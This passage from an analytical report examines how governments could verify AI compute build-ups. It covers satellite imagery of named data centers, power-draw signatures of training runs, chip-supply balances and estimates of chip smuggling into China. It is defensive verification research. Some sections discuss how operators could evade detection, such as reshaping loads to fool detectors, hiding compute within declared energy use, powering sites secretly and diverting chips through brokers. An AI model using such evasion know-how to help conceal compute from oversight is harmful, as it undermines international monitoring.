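| August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 170 | 81,000 |

The analysts used small clues to judge whether a building was running. A satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so moving fan blades leave colored smears in the picture. Water vapor over a cooling tower and cars in front of the hall also suggest that the building is running.

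The Horinger site is also evidence against the doubt *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raised earlier, that images could distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. Only two of Horinger's three zones have the cooling capacity that Epoch AI associates with AI work, so Epoch AI leaves the third out of its count. This is sensible, but it relies on a judgment about typical equipment, and an operator could run AI chips in a hall with ordinary cooling by spreading them out.

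If the IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of 170 MW, it lies between about 120 and 240 MW, and the compute between about 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents. This range reflects only the uncertainty in power. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips fill the halls, and it reduces its estimates because reports say that only about 76% of the racks in the Horinger New Area are in use. If all the racks were in use, the compute would be about a third higher. If the halls contained chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Nothing suggests that they do, but the reason to rule it out is what Epoch AI knows about Huawei's chips, not anything in the images.

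The timeline also has no entry between June 2025 and March 2026, so an analyst can only interpolate between those dates. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of Epoch AI's data, interpolates this way for every site and warns that images from June and November don't show what happened in August. A government could fill such gaps by photographing a site every few days, but only if it knew the site was worth watching.

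### Where the announcements and the images disagreed

The Federation of American Scientists tested what images add by comparing them with what companies and utilities had announced.

Its first case is a data center at Ajman in the UAE. Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each there, 100 MW in total. An image from 3 May 2024 already showed two fenced construction yards, more than five months before Khazna announced the project. On 15 October 2024 the company said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before was consistent with this. It showed the outline of the site and a dark line, which a sharper image in November showed to be the start of a road.

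Khazna's reports then stopped matching the satellite images. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground in the eastern part of the site. The steel was nearly complete on 22 August, and a roof was well advanced by 13 November. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", a possibility raised in the study. The schedule also slipped. In October 2024 Khazna expected to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was promising the first phase for December 2026. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so the original date was ambitious.

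A rival relying on the announcements would have thought this project was more than a year ahead of where it was. Overestimating progress is dangerous in a standoff because the other side seems closer to success, which leaves less time to think. Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress, and governments may have political ones, so satellite images are a useful check on their claims.

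The second case is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, which the study examined in an image from 19 October 2025. Three substations stand around the main hall. The local utility had published a map showing that one could supply 8 MW and that another, not yet built at the time, would supply 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the second, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans for a further 150 MW. The cooling equipment was less conclusive. Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which agrees only loosely with the published figure of 300 MW.

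The most striking discrepancy at Memphis was that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and the October image shows 12. The photographs that exposed the violation came from an airplane that campaigners had hired, and rival states can't charter planes over each other's sites, such as Memphis and Hohhot. The study suggests that satellite images would also have been good enough to count the turbines, which seems right given their size, but nobody seems to have used one to detect the extra 20.

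### Does any of this measure AI?

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread because the number of chips, their type and the power they draw are all hard to determine from a view of the roof. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can't show chips but can independently confirm visible infrastructure and construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity.

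The reply rightly concedes most of the point about chips, since the buildings in Omaha show that the outside of a hall reveals little about the compute inside. Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about estimating power. An estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a 50 MW site from a 200 MW one, which is mostly what an analyst needs to know when choosing which of a rival's campuses to worry about.

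The two sides also mean different things by tracking. The study means measuring a campus whose location is known, while its critics mean following compute as it spreads to new owners and places. The study largely agrees with its critics that satellite images are poorly suited to the second task. Images are a poor way to find data centers from scratch, according to the study, and even very large ones may look too generic to recognize unless the analyst already knows where they are. Its case studies don't contradict this, since both sites were famous before the Federation looked at them.

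### Heat from orbit

An ordinary satellite image shows that a building is finished but gives only indirect signs that the machines inside are on. A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so it could show more directly which chillers and transformers are working. It also works at night. Thermal images might reveal that a hall that looks complete is empty, or that an old hall is back in use.

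The evidence that thermal satellite images can show which parts of a site are running comes mainly from the company that sells them. In December 2025 the British firm SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels (SatVu, 2025). It said the heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards made clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The obvious test would be to compare the image with the operator's power records, but nobody has published such a comparison. SatVu had taken the image some time earlier with HotSat-1, whose camera had since failed, and the company had no satellite in orbit when it released the image (Payload, *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*). HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026.

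SatVu's marketing piece *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises continuous oversight "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared, and a single satellite sees any one place only briefly as it passes. The company told DataCentreNews UK that a future constellation could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, which would be closer to continuous.

At 3.5 meters, one thermal pixel covers the area of more than 100 pixels in the images that analysts use to count fans. A cooling tower fan of the size used in Omaha would be about one and a half thermal pixels wide. Thermal images are therefore more likely to show whether a block of equipment is on than how much it can handle, and should work best alongside a sharp ordinary image of the same place. The Federation did not test thermal images but lists them as a subject for future research. An analyst would also need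 other evidence to tell a bitcoin mine from an AI data center in a thermal image like the one of Rockdale, because both give off megawatts of heat day and night.

### Why ten megawatts is about the limit

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested how well a software classifier could recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of those four was a small university cluster.

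Four misses are very few to base a limit on, and the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW on which to test the classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that a more determined effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do things that open researchers can't.

Data centers probably become gradually harder to identify from satellites as their power falls from 10 MW to 1 MW, though the exact limit is unknown. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and large cooling towers are unusual next to such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A 1 MW data center would probably use air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals, hotels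 and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit, of the kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

A perfect score on large sites also doesn't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in a search. If a country has a million large buildings and a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts would have to check a thousand ordinary buildings along with perhaps a few dozen real sites. A government could manage that by sorting them with sharper images. Still, recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one among a million buildings, which explains how Clymer's result can be right while the Federation is doubtful about finding data centers from scratch.

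The detection limit is in megawatts, but the previous section's target is in H100-equivalents, and the number of H100-equivalents a megawatt can power keeps changing. At the ratio Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, a 10 MW site holds about 4,800 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 10,000 would need about 21 MW, so the analysts would probably see it. With the chips in Colossus 2, 10 MW supports about 12,000. Epoch AI expects a fifth building at Google's Omaha site in 2028 to hold about 400,000 H100-equivalents on the same 79 MW as the first, and at that rate 10 MW would support about 50,000. On the previous section's assumptions, a site that satellites might overlook could then perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days. In this respect, Chinese projects that depend on less efficient domestic chips are easier to watch than American ones.

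### How much of the world is on the map

In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, or about 15%. A year later it covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15,700 MW. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the map covers 46% of the AI compute in operation, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

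Much of the remainder is probably just obscure. The researchers focus on the largest sites and those that opened in 2024 or later, and they acknowledge that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute. A small nonprofit raised its coverage from 15% to 46% in a year using commercial images and public records, which suggests that a large intelligence service could do considerably better. But most of the sites on the map are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. The map is best there but least needed, because American companies announce their projects, local authorities publish the permits, and journalists write about both.

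Only three of the 86 sites in the version Globaia charted were Chinese, which Globaia attributed to what researchers can verify from open sources, not to where the compute is. Official totals give some idea of how much Chinese compute the chart misses. In May 2026 the research firm Trivium China (2026) relayed state media reports that Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS (277 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second) of AI compute, about 17% of the national total. If officials count in 16-bit numbers, this is equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and the national total to about 1.6 million.

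The Horinger and Ulanqab sites together hold about 204,000 H100-equivalents, which is nearly three-quarters of the provincial figure but only about an eighth of the national one. The provincial comparison is inexact because the dates don't match. Both sites were still growing, and half of Horinger's compute arrived after May. Old or idle machines may also inflate the reported totals, and the central government has repeatedly warned local officials against building low-quality data centers. Even so, most of the compute that China reports is at sites that public researchers have not mapped.

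Comparing the largest known data centers in the US and China is a risky way to compare the countries, because China's largest may be one that nobody outside China has found. The gap between the known sites is wide. A November 2026 Epoch AI report found that Horinger had 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, and the newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers that to less than 6%. VNET's Ulanqab campus, which may be running chips for the Chinese company ByteDance, already has 50% more compute than Horinger. Epoch AI expects it to reach 700 MW in 2027, and one image shows a ninth building there with all its chillers installed and only its roof unfinished.

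## Using electricity to find sites and tell whether they are running

Satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus show how many cooling towers it has and, on a few days a year, whether the fans were turning. A record of the campus's electricity use would show how heavily the machines were used in every hour between images. That record belongs to the company that sells the power, so a foreign government must rely on satellite images and public information unless it can steal the data.

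### How much power a cluster draws

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the servers for 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and the servers for 5,000 draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Epoch AI's 14% allowance for networking and storage raises the larger cluster's IT power to about 148 MW, and cooling and electrical losses bring the whole site to between 180 and 210 MW. At 180 MW, the site would use about 1.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. That is equal to nearly 1% of the roughly 176 TWh that American data centers used in 2023, an estimate cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026).

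These figures are based on the manufacturer's power rating, which real machines don't always reach. Vercellino and colleagues, who work at an American government laboratory, also cite tests in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rating of 10.2. An analyst who somehow learned that a hall's servers were drawing 105 MW and used the rating to estimate the number of chips would get about 82,000 H100s when there might be 100,000. That error is tolerable, and much smaller than the error from guessing the wrong kind of chip.

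Power also becomes a weaker clue every year. AI chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need only about 36 MW if its chips were three years newer than the H100.

### What a foreign state can see

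A site that takes 100 MW from the grid needs high-voltage lines and a substation, which are usually in the open. Analysts can therefore find sites by following new lines and checking what stands at the end of each one, which is far less work than examining every large building in the country. A state could bury the lines, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats this as unlikely.

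The size of a substation sets a rough upper limit on the power a site can draw. The Memphis estimate relied on a capacity figure that the utility had published for a neighboring substation, but a rival's utility may not publish such figures. Operators also tend to install more capacity than they use, so the real load may be well below the limit.

To learn how the load changes over time, the analyst needs actual readings, and what they reveal depends on how often the meter takes them:

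| Time between readings | What they can show | Who normally has them |
|---|---|---|
| A month | How big a customer the site is | The utility, for its bills |
| An hour or less | Whether the load falls at night | The utility |
| Half a second or less | The rhythm of a training run | A grid operator with fast sensors nearby, or whoever owns a meter on the site's supply cable |

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the main limit on power monitoring between adversaries to be that it requires the utility's cooperation. Without formal verification, a government has to use agents or hackers to get any of these readings.

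### A flat load, and who else has one

Offices and shops use much less electricity at night, but a data center's load stays high around the clock because its computers are too expensive to leave idle. A site whose hourly electricity use hardly changes between noon and 3 a.m. is therefore unlikely to be a typical commercial customer, and if it uses 10 MW or more, a data center is a reasonable guess.

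Many facilities other than AI data centers use a lot of power around the clock. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. They thought this was probably an undercount, since it missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Their combined capacity is about 10,275 MW, about two-thirds of the IT power of all 99 AI sites on Epoch AI's map. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also run day and night.

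Most data centers are also false leads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI. The AI share has surely risen since then, and so has the number of large sites, so both counts are out of date. The AI sites on Epoch AI's map, which is weighted toward recent ones, average nearly 160 MW.

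Images rule out many of the lookalikes, because a paper mill doesn't resemble a data hall from above. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with electricity data, because a building that looks ordinary may have an odd load, and a building with an odd load may turn out to be a smelter. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to distinguish from AI data centers, since they also consist of halls full of computers with cooling equipment outside. But miners often switch off when electricity becomes expensive, because the coins they would mine are then worth less than the power, and an hourly record of electricity use would show these shutdowns. The owner of a hall of AI chips would lose far more by stopping.

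The method soon stops working as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 MW. The United States alone has millions of commercial customers with loads of around 100 kW.

### Telling training from serving users

Training keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months. At the hourly resolution that grid planners use, its load resembles that of a large, steady industrial customer, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). The load from answering users' requests (*inference*) rises and falls with demand. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements from cloud data centers in which training clusters peaked within about 3% of the power available to them, while inference clusters stayed about 21% below it.

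An analyst with hourly records could use this, but not with much confidence. Only someone who knows how much power the operator set aside can detect the difference of a fifth. A service with users on several continents has no nightly drop in demand, and an operator can fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent. Months of steady load near the site's maximum would be a reason to suspect training, but wouldn't prove it.

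Power readings taken several times a second could help distinguish training from inference. In a training run, all the chips draw less power while they exchange results, and the cycle of computing and exchanging repeats about once a second. Published measurements suggest that computing fills 55% to 80% of each cycle and that power drops by about 30% during the exchange. On a run with 100,000 H100s, the load would swing by 30 to 40 MW each cycle. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive at random and the servers constantly reshuffle them.

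Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data center's supply could detect this beat. The beat is harder to detect than a fixed frequency because it drifts when overheated chips and congested links slow a run down. They used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a drifting tone. With five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the windows without one. A simpler test that assumes a steady tone detected 98% when the beat's frequency was constant, but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

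The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and with one every two seconds the method did no better than chance. An ordinary billing meter, which takes a reading every 15 minutes or every hour, would be useless for this method.

A detector with a 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute window would flag an innocent site about three times a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore add up the evidence across windows, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent activity. When operators knew the detector and reshaped their work to fool it, it still caught them within a day in at least 87% of runs.

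All of this comes from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues modeled a data center's load because facility-scale measurements are proprietary, and they built their own model of inference without checking it against real traces. They plan to test the method with an external meter on real clusters. They also warn that it detects any regular cycle, not just those from training. Large batches of queued requests can produce one, and so can the power controls inside the chips. Many operators already smooth their training loads to reduce strain on the grid, so the training cycle may also be fainter in practice than in the model.

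The real measurements so far were made with direct access to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran seventeen language models and twenty-five other programs. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been given before. The brief model update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognize. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached about 98% accuracy by reading nine of the chip's own counters once a second. An inspector might use either method, but a foreign government would need an agent in the building or control of the data center's software.

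Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power use of H100s ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, and published the data. The power traces behind other studies are mostly unreleased, according to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026). But their largest runs used 64 chips, and they relied on a computer model to scale the results up to a whole facility. Nobody outside the industry has yet shown on a real campus of 100,000 chips that a meter at the fence can be used to tell training from inference.

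### Why megawatt-hours don't give FLOP

Even a perfect record leaves the amount of computation uncertain. The relation looks simple:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Energy per operation is hard to estimate because it depends on the number format, how far data travels within the machine and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all three, and a power meter shows none of them. A second paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), measured how much hidden work this allows on Nvidia's older A100 chips. The analysis assumed that an operator had truthfully declared some work and estimated how much undeclared work could fit within the same energy use. In the worst case, meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. A schedule constructed for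 the paper hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. With much more cooperation, including the right to rerun the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

A government watching from abroad doesn't even have the declaration to start from. It can use electricity data to tell that a campus is running hard and how much its activity has grown since last winter, but it should not use that data to work out whether a run has passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

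### Readings from beyond the fence

Some electrical traces of a data center reach the surrounding grid. Large numbers of computer power supplies can cause *harmonics*, which are distortions of the smooth wave of alternating current. Whisker Labs, an American company, detects these with about a million sensors in private homes. Data Center Dynamics reported that in a Bloomberg analysis of the company's data, more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of large data center activity.

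Data centers cluster near cities, where many Americans live and where other equipment also distorts the current, so distortion near a data center is weak evidence that the data center caused it. The county figures reported by CleanTechnica are more convincing. In the average county, 1.7% of the sensors had at least one monthly reading above the threshold for bad harmonics. In Prince William County, Virginia, which has more than 1,000 MW of data centers, about 6% of 1,100 sensors did, nearly all of them within 7 miles of significant data center activity. Even there, most homes showed nothing unusual, and harmonics can't be used to tell whether the computers run AI or store photographs. A foreign intelligence service would also have to get thousands of sensors into homes in the rival's country, and satellite images would probably already have shown it where the data centers are.

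The power swings from training might be detectable from farther away. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) describes a simulation in which a data center's load pulsed about once a second and the grid's frequency clearly oscillated at the same rate. Anyone can measure grid frequency at a wall socket, including embassy staff. If the effect holds on real grids, this is the only method described here that could detect training from many miles away without the utility's help. But instabilities in the simulated grid strengthened the oscillation, and real grids have other sources of slow oscillation. The measurement also would not show which of a country's campuses was responsible.

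Grid operators are in a much better position because they have fast sensors, called phasor measurement units, across their networks. According to NASPI, a North American forum for this technology, these sensors are widely used to detect oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 cycles per second, a range that includes the regular power swings of AI training. They may make faster oscillations look much smaller than they are, according to NASPI's description of a separate talk. Sentient Energy, which sells grid monitoring equipment, describes a case from October 2024 in which Texas operators noticed an oscillation of 23 cycles per second near a large electronic load and saw it weaken as the load's demand fell. A state can learn a good deal about data centers on its own grid from equipment it already has, and a rival could learn the same by hacking into the operator's systems.

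### Sites that make their own power

A site with its own generators may not appear in the local utility's records. Musk's first Colossus data center in Memphis ran on gas turbines while it waited for its grid connection, and Colossus 2 draws on turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Analysts relying on the utility's figures would have underestimated both.

A data center that leaves the grid and runs on gas turbines is still hard to hide. The turbines need a pipeline and give off a lot of heat, and campaigners counted the ones at Memphis from an airplane. Leaving the grid removes one kind of evidence but adds another that satellites can collect. Off-grid supply may come to look less suspicious, though. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that American plans for data centers to bring their own generation could make it normal.

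Military reactors would be harder to spot. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts. The paper concludes that a state could feasibly, though not easily, set up hundreds of megawatts in secret for training spread over several sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 148 MW of IT power, so one of the larger reactors would be enough for a cluster close to that size.

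This probably overstates how much spare power naval reactors could supply. Most of a naval reactor's energy normally turns a propeller, so using it for computers would take extra generators, and a reactor on patrol can't power a data center on land. A navy would have to give up ships or build extra reactors, and rival intelligence services watch nuclear submarines more closely than almost anything else. China also has far fewer naval reactors than the United States, so this would be harder for China. Still, analysts can't treat the absence of a large load on the grid as proof that a military base holds no large cluster.

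### An open grid and a closed one

Chinese analysts can find much of the evidence about American sites in public records. These include the building permits and local legal documents behind Epoch AI's map, which 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. Several American grid operators also publish lists or totals of the projects waiting for a connection, which can reveal a site before anyone clears the land. Regulators publish accounts of grid accidents, which can show that data centers are running. In 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in Virginia, 1,500 MW of data center load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds, and the public report on the event showed that at least that much had been running.

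Large cloud companies rarely disclose how much power their sites use, which they regard as a commercial secret. A foreign reader can therefore learn from public sources how much power an American site may draw, but seldom how much it does draw.

China publishes less about individual sites, but it does release some information. In 2022 the government approved eight national computing hubs, including one in Inner Mongolia, which gave foreign analysts places to search by satellite. State media report how much computing power some provinces have. China also publishes monthly national electricity statistics, but they are far too coarse for this purpose. The country uses about 10,000 TWh a year, an average of more than 1,100,000 MW, and a campus with 100,000 H100s would account for less than 0.02% of that. Even all of China's reported AI compute would need only about 3,300 MW of IT power, or 0.3%,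 if it used as much power per unit of compute as Horinger.

To learn the load of a particular Chinese site, a foreign government would need the grid company's own records. A handful of state companies supply nearly all of China's electricity, so a spy with access to one of them could in principle see the hourly demand of a great many large customers at once. The United States, by contrast, has about 3,000 utilities. But Collins and Bronk (2025), writing for Rice University's Baker Institute, are concerned about the positions that companies linked to China already hold in American cloud and grid infrastructure.

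## Counting chips from factory to data center

Satellite images and electricity records describe places, so they are little help with a cluster whose location nobody knows. Its chips, however, came out of a factory, and very few factories can make them. If a rival has acquired two million chips and analysts can point to the buildings that hold one million, it can't be hiding more than the other million. This calculation is the *chip balance*:

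unplaced chips = chips made + chips imported − chips lost or retired − chips at known sites

IAEA inspectors draw up similar balances for plutonium, but they begin with the operator's declaration and can weigh the material. An analyst counting chips without a treaty has to estimate every term, and all the errors end up in the remainder.

Analysts estimate the number of chips made from the manufacturers' accounts or from the parts they used. They count imports from sales and customs records and add an estimate of smuggled chips. They find most of the known sites in satellite images. Chips break, and operators switch off old ones when newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but these losses are hard to count because a retired chip usually still works and its owner can sell it. An analyst who wants an upper limit should therefore subtract only chips that are very probably scrap. Epoch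 AI calculates its public totals by adding up sales, without subtracting losses.

### The companies that make counting possible

Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced *logic*, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. It also dominates *packaging*, which joins the logic to the memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make large quantities of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), the stacks of memory that sit beside the logic and supply it with data. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

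An analyst can check a chip count against the supply of parts. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large pieces of logic to eight stacks of HBM, so if the memory makers delivered six million stacks, Nvidia can't have made more than 750,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of how much TSMC logic, TSMC packaging and HBM each leading chip designer used in 2024 and 2025, but the estimates don't show where the finished chips went.

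A state could try to avoid the count by making chips in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible today for frontier chips because such factories are too large and complex. Secret production will become easier if older, simpler chips suffice for a dangerous project, but they still expect a secret factory to be easier to find than the data center it supplies.

The count gets less precise at each step away from the factory. TSMC knows how much logic it delivered to Nvidia, Nvidia knows which server maker took the chips, and the server maker knows who bought the servers, but only the buyer knows which building they are in. According to Epoch AI, the chip companies also record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips may not be running until weeks or months later. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold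 each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest three months account for about a fifth of all the AI compute ever sold. A good deal of the compute that looks hidden at any moment has therefore been sold but is not yet running.

### Testing the million-chip limit

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's ownership data to work out a rough global balance of chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million had other owners.

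These are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Many of the "other" owners are of known kinds, including smaller cloud companies such as Nebius and Lambda, national laboratories, businesses that buy their own machines, and projects backed by governments outside the United States (about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They take this as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster.

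That limit of a million H100-equivalents rules out a hidden copy of Colossus 2, which has nearly 1.5 million, but not much below that. A million would make ten clusters of 100,000, or a hundred of the size chosen earlier as the detection target. On the earlier assumptions, they could together perform 10²⁸ FLOP in 290 days, about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The million is also a judgment about how many owners further research would identify, and nobody has yet done that research.

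Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't record which country a chip is in, let alone which building, so a government could take chips from a well-known company for a secret project without changing a count by owner. A true chip balance subtracts only chips at known sites. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, they had a figure of 15% for the share of the world's AI compute that Epoch AI had mapped. By that figure, about 17 million H100-equivalents were at unknown locations. The mapped share has since risen to 46%.

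Most of that compute belongs to American companies, so it doesn't matter to a government worried about China. The useful balance covers only the rival, and China's depends heavily on undeclared imports.

### How many chips smugglers bring into China

The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Analysts can estimate legal imports from company reports. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. Chinese customers bought nearly $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington began requiring export licenses for it in April 2025.

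Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI compute. At the top of the interval, China would have acquired more compute through smuggling than through legal purchases and its own factories combined.

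The estimate combines two calculations. One starts outside China, with nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and journalists, went missing from legitimate trade. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the flow, with a median of 25%. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

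The other calculation starts with the sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by an annual volume of somewhere between about 200 and 12,000 chips each, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI then drew random values from both estimates and took a weighted average, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips.

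The two results are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both rely on press reports and may count some of the same chips. The 25% detection rate is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, not on any measurement of chip smuggling. The averaging also narrows the interval, so a realistic range would probably be wider than the published one.

Earlier estimates overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for that year. It thinks the number grew to 280,000 in 2025, and that the smuggled compute grew faster, roughly tripling, because smugglers had moved on to Nvidia's newer chips.

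A few large cases supply most of the missing chips:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment, 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press investigation |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Singapore fraud case, 2025 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | Singapore fraud case, 2025 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | US plea deal, 2025 |
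| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 | US criminal charges, 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | US indictment, 2025 |

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May of 2025, but other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the total did. Most of the allegations in the table remain unproven in court.

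The figure for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, comes from comparing its chip imports with the chips counted at its sites. According to Bloomberg, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may be in China, in a warehouse, or with a legitimate buyer, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's complex ownership may include links to China.

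### What smuggling shows about tracking shipments

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence that anyone diverts its chips. According to Quartz, he argued that the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track, but Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him. The weight Huang cited is for a full rack. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so two people can lift one into a van.

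Inspecting the buyer doesn't necessarily prevent diversion. A broker calling himself William handled a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, supposedly for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 among the chips that smugglers diverted and resold.

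Public shipping records show only a small fraction of chip smuggling. C4ADS searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million. At $30,000 per chip, that is about 450 chips, or roughly a thousandth of the number Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips in just over six months, bundled into larger contracts with obscure suppliers.

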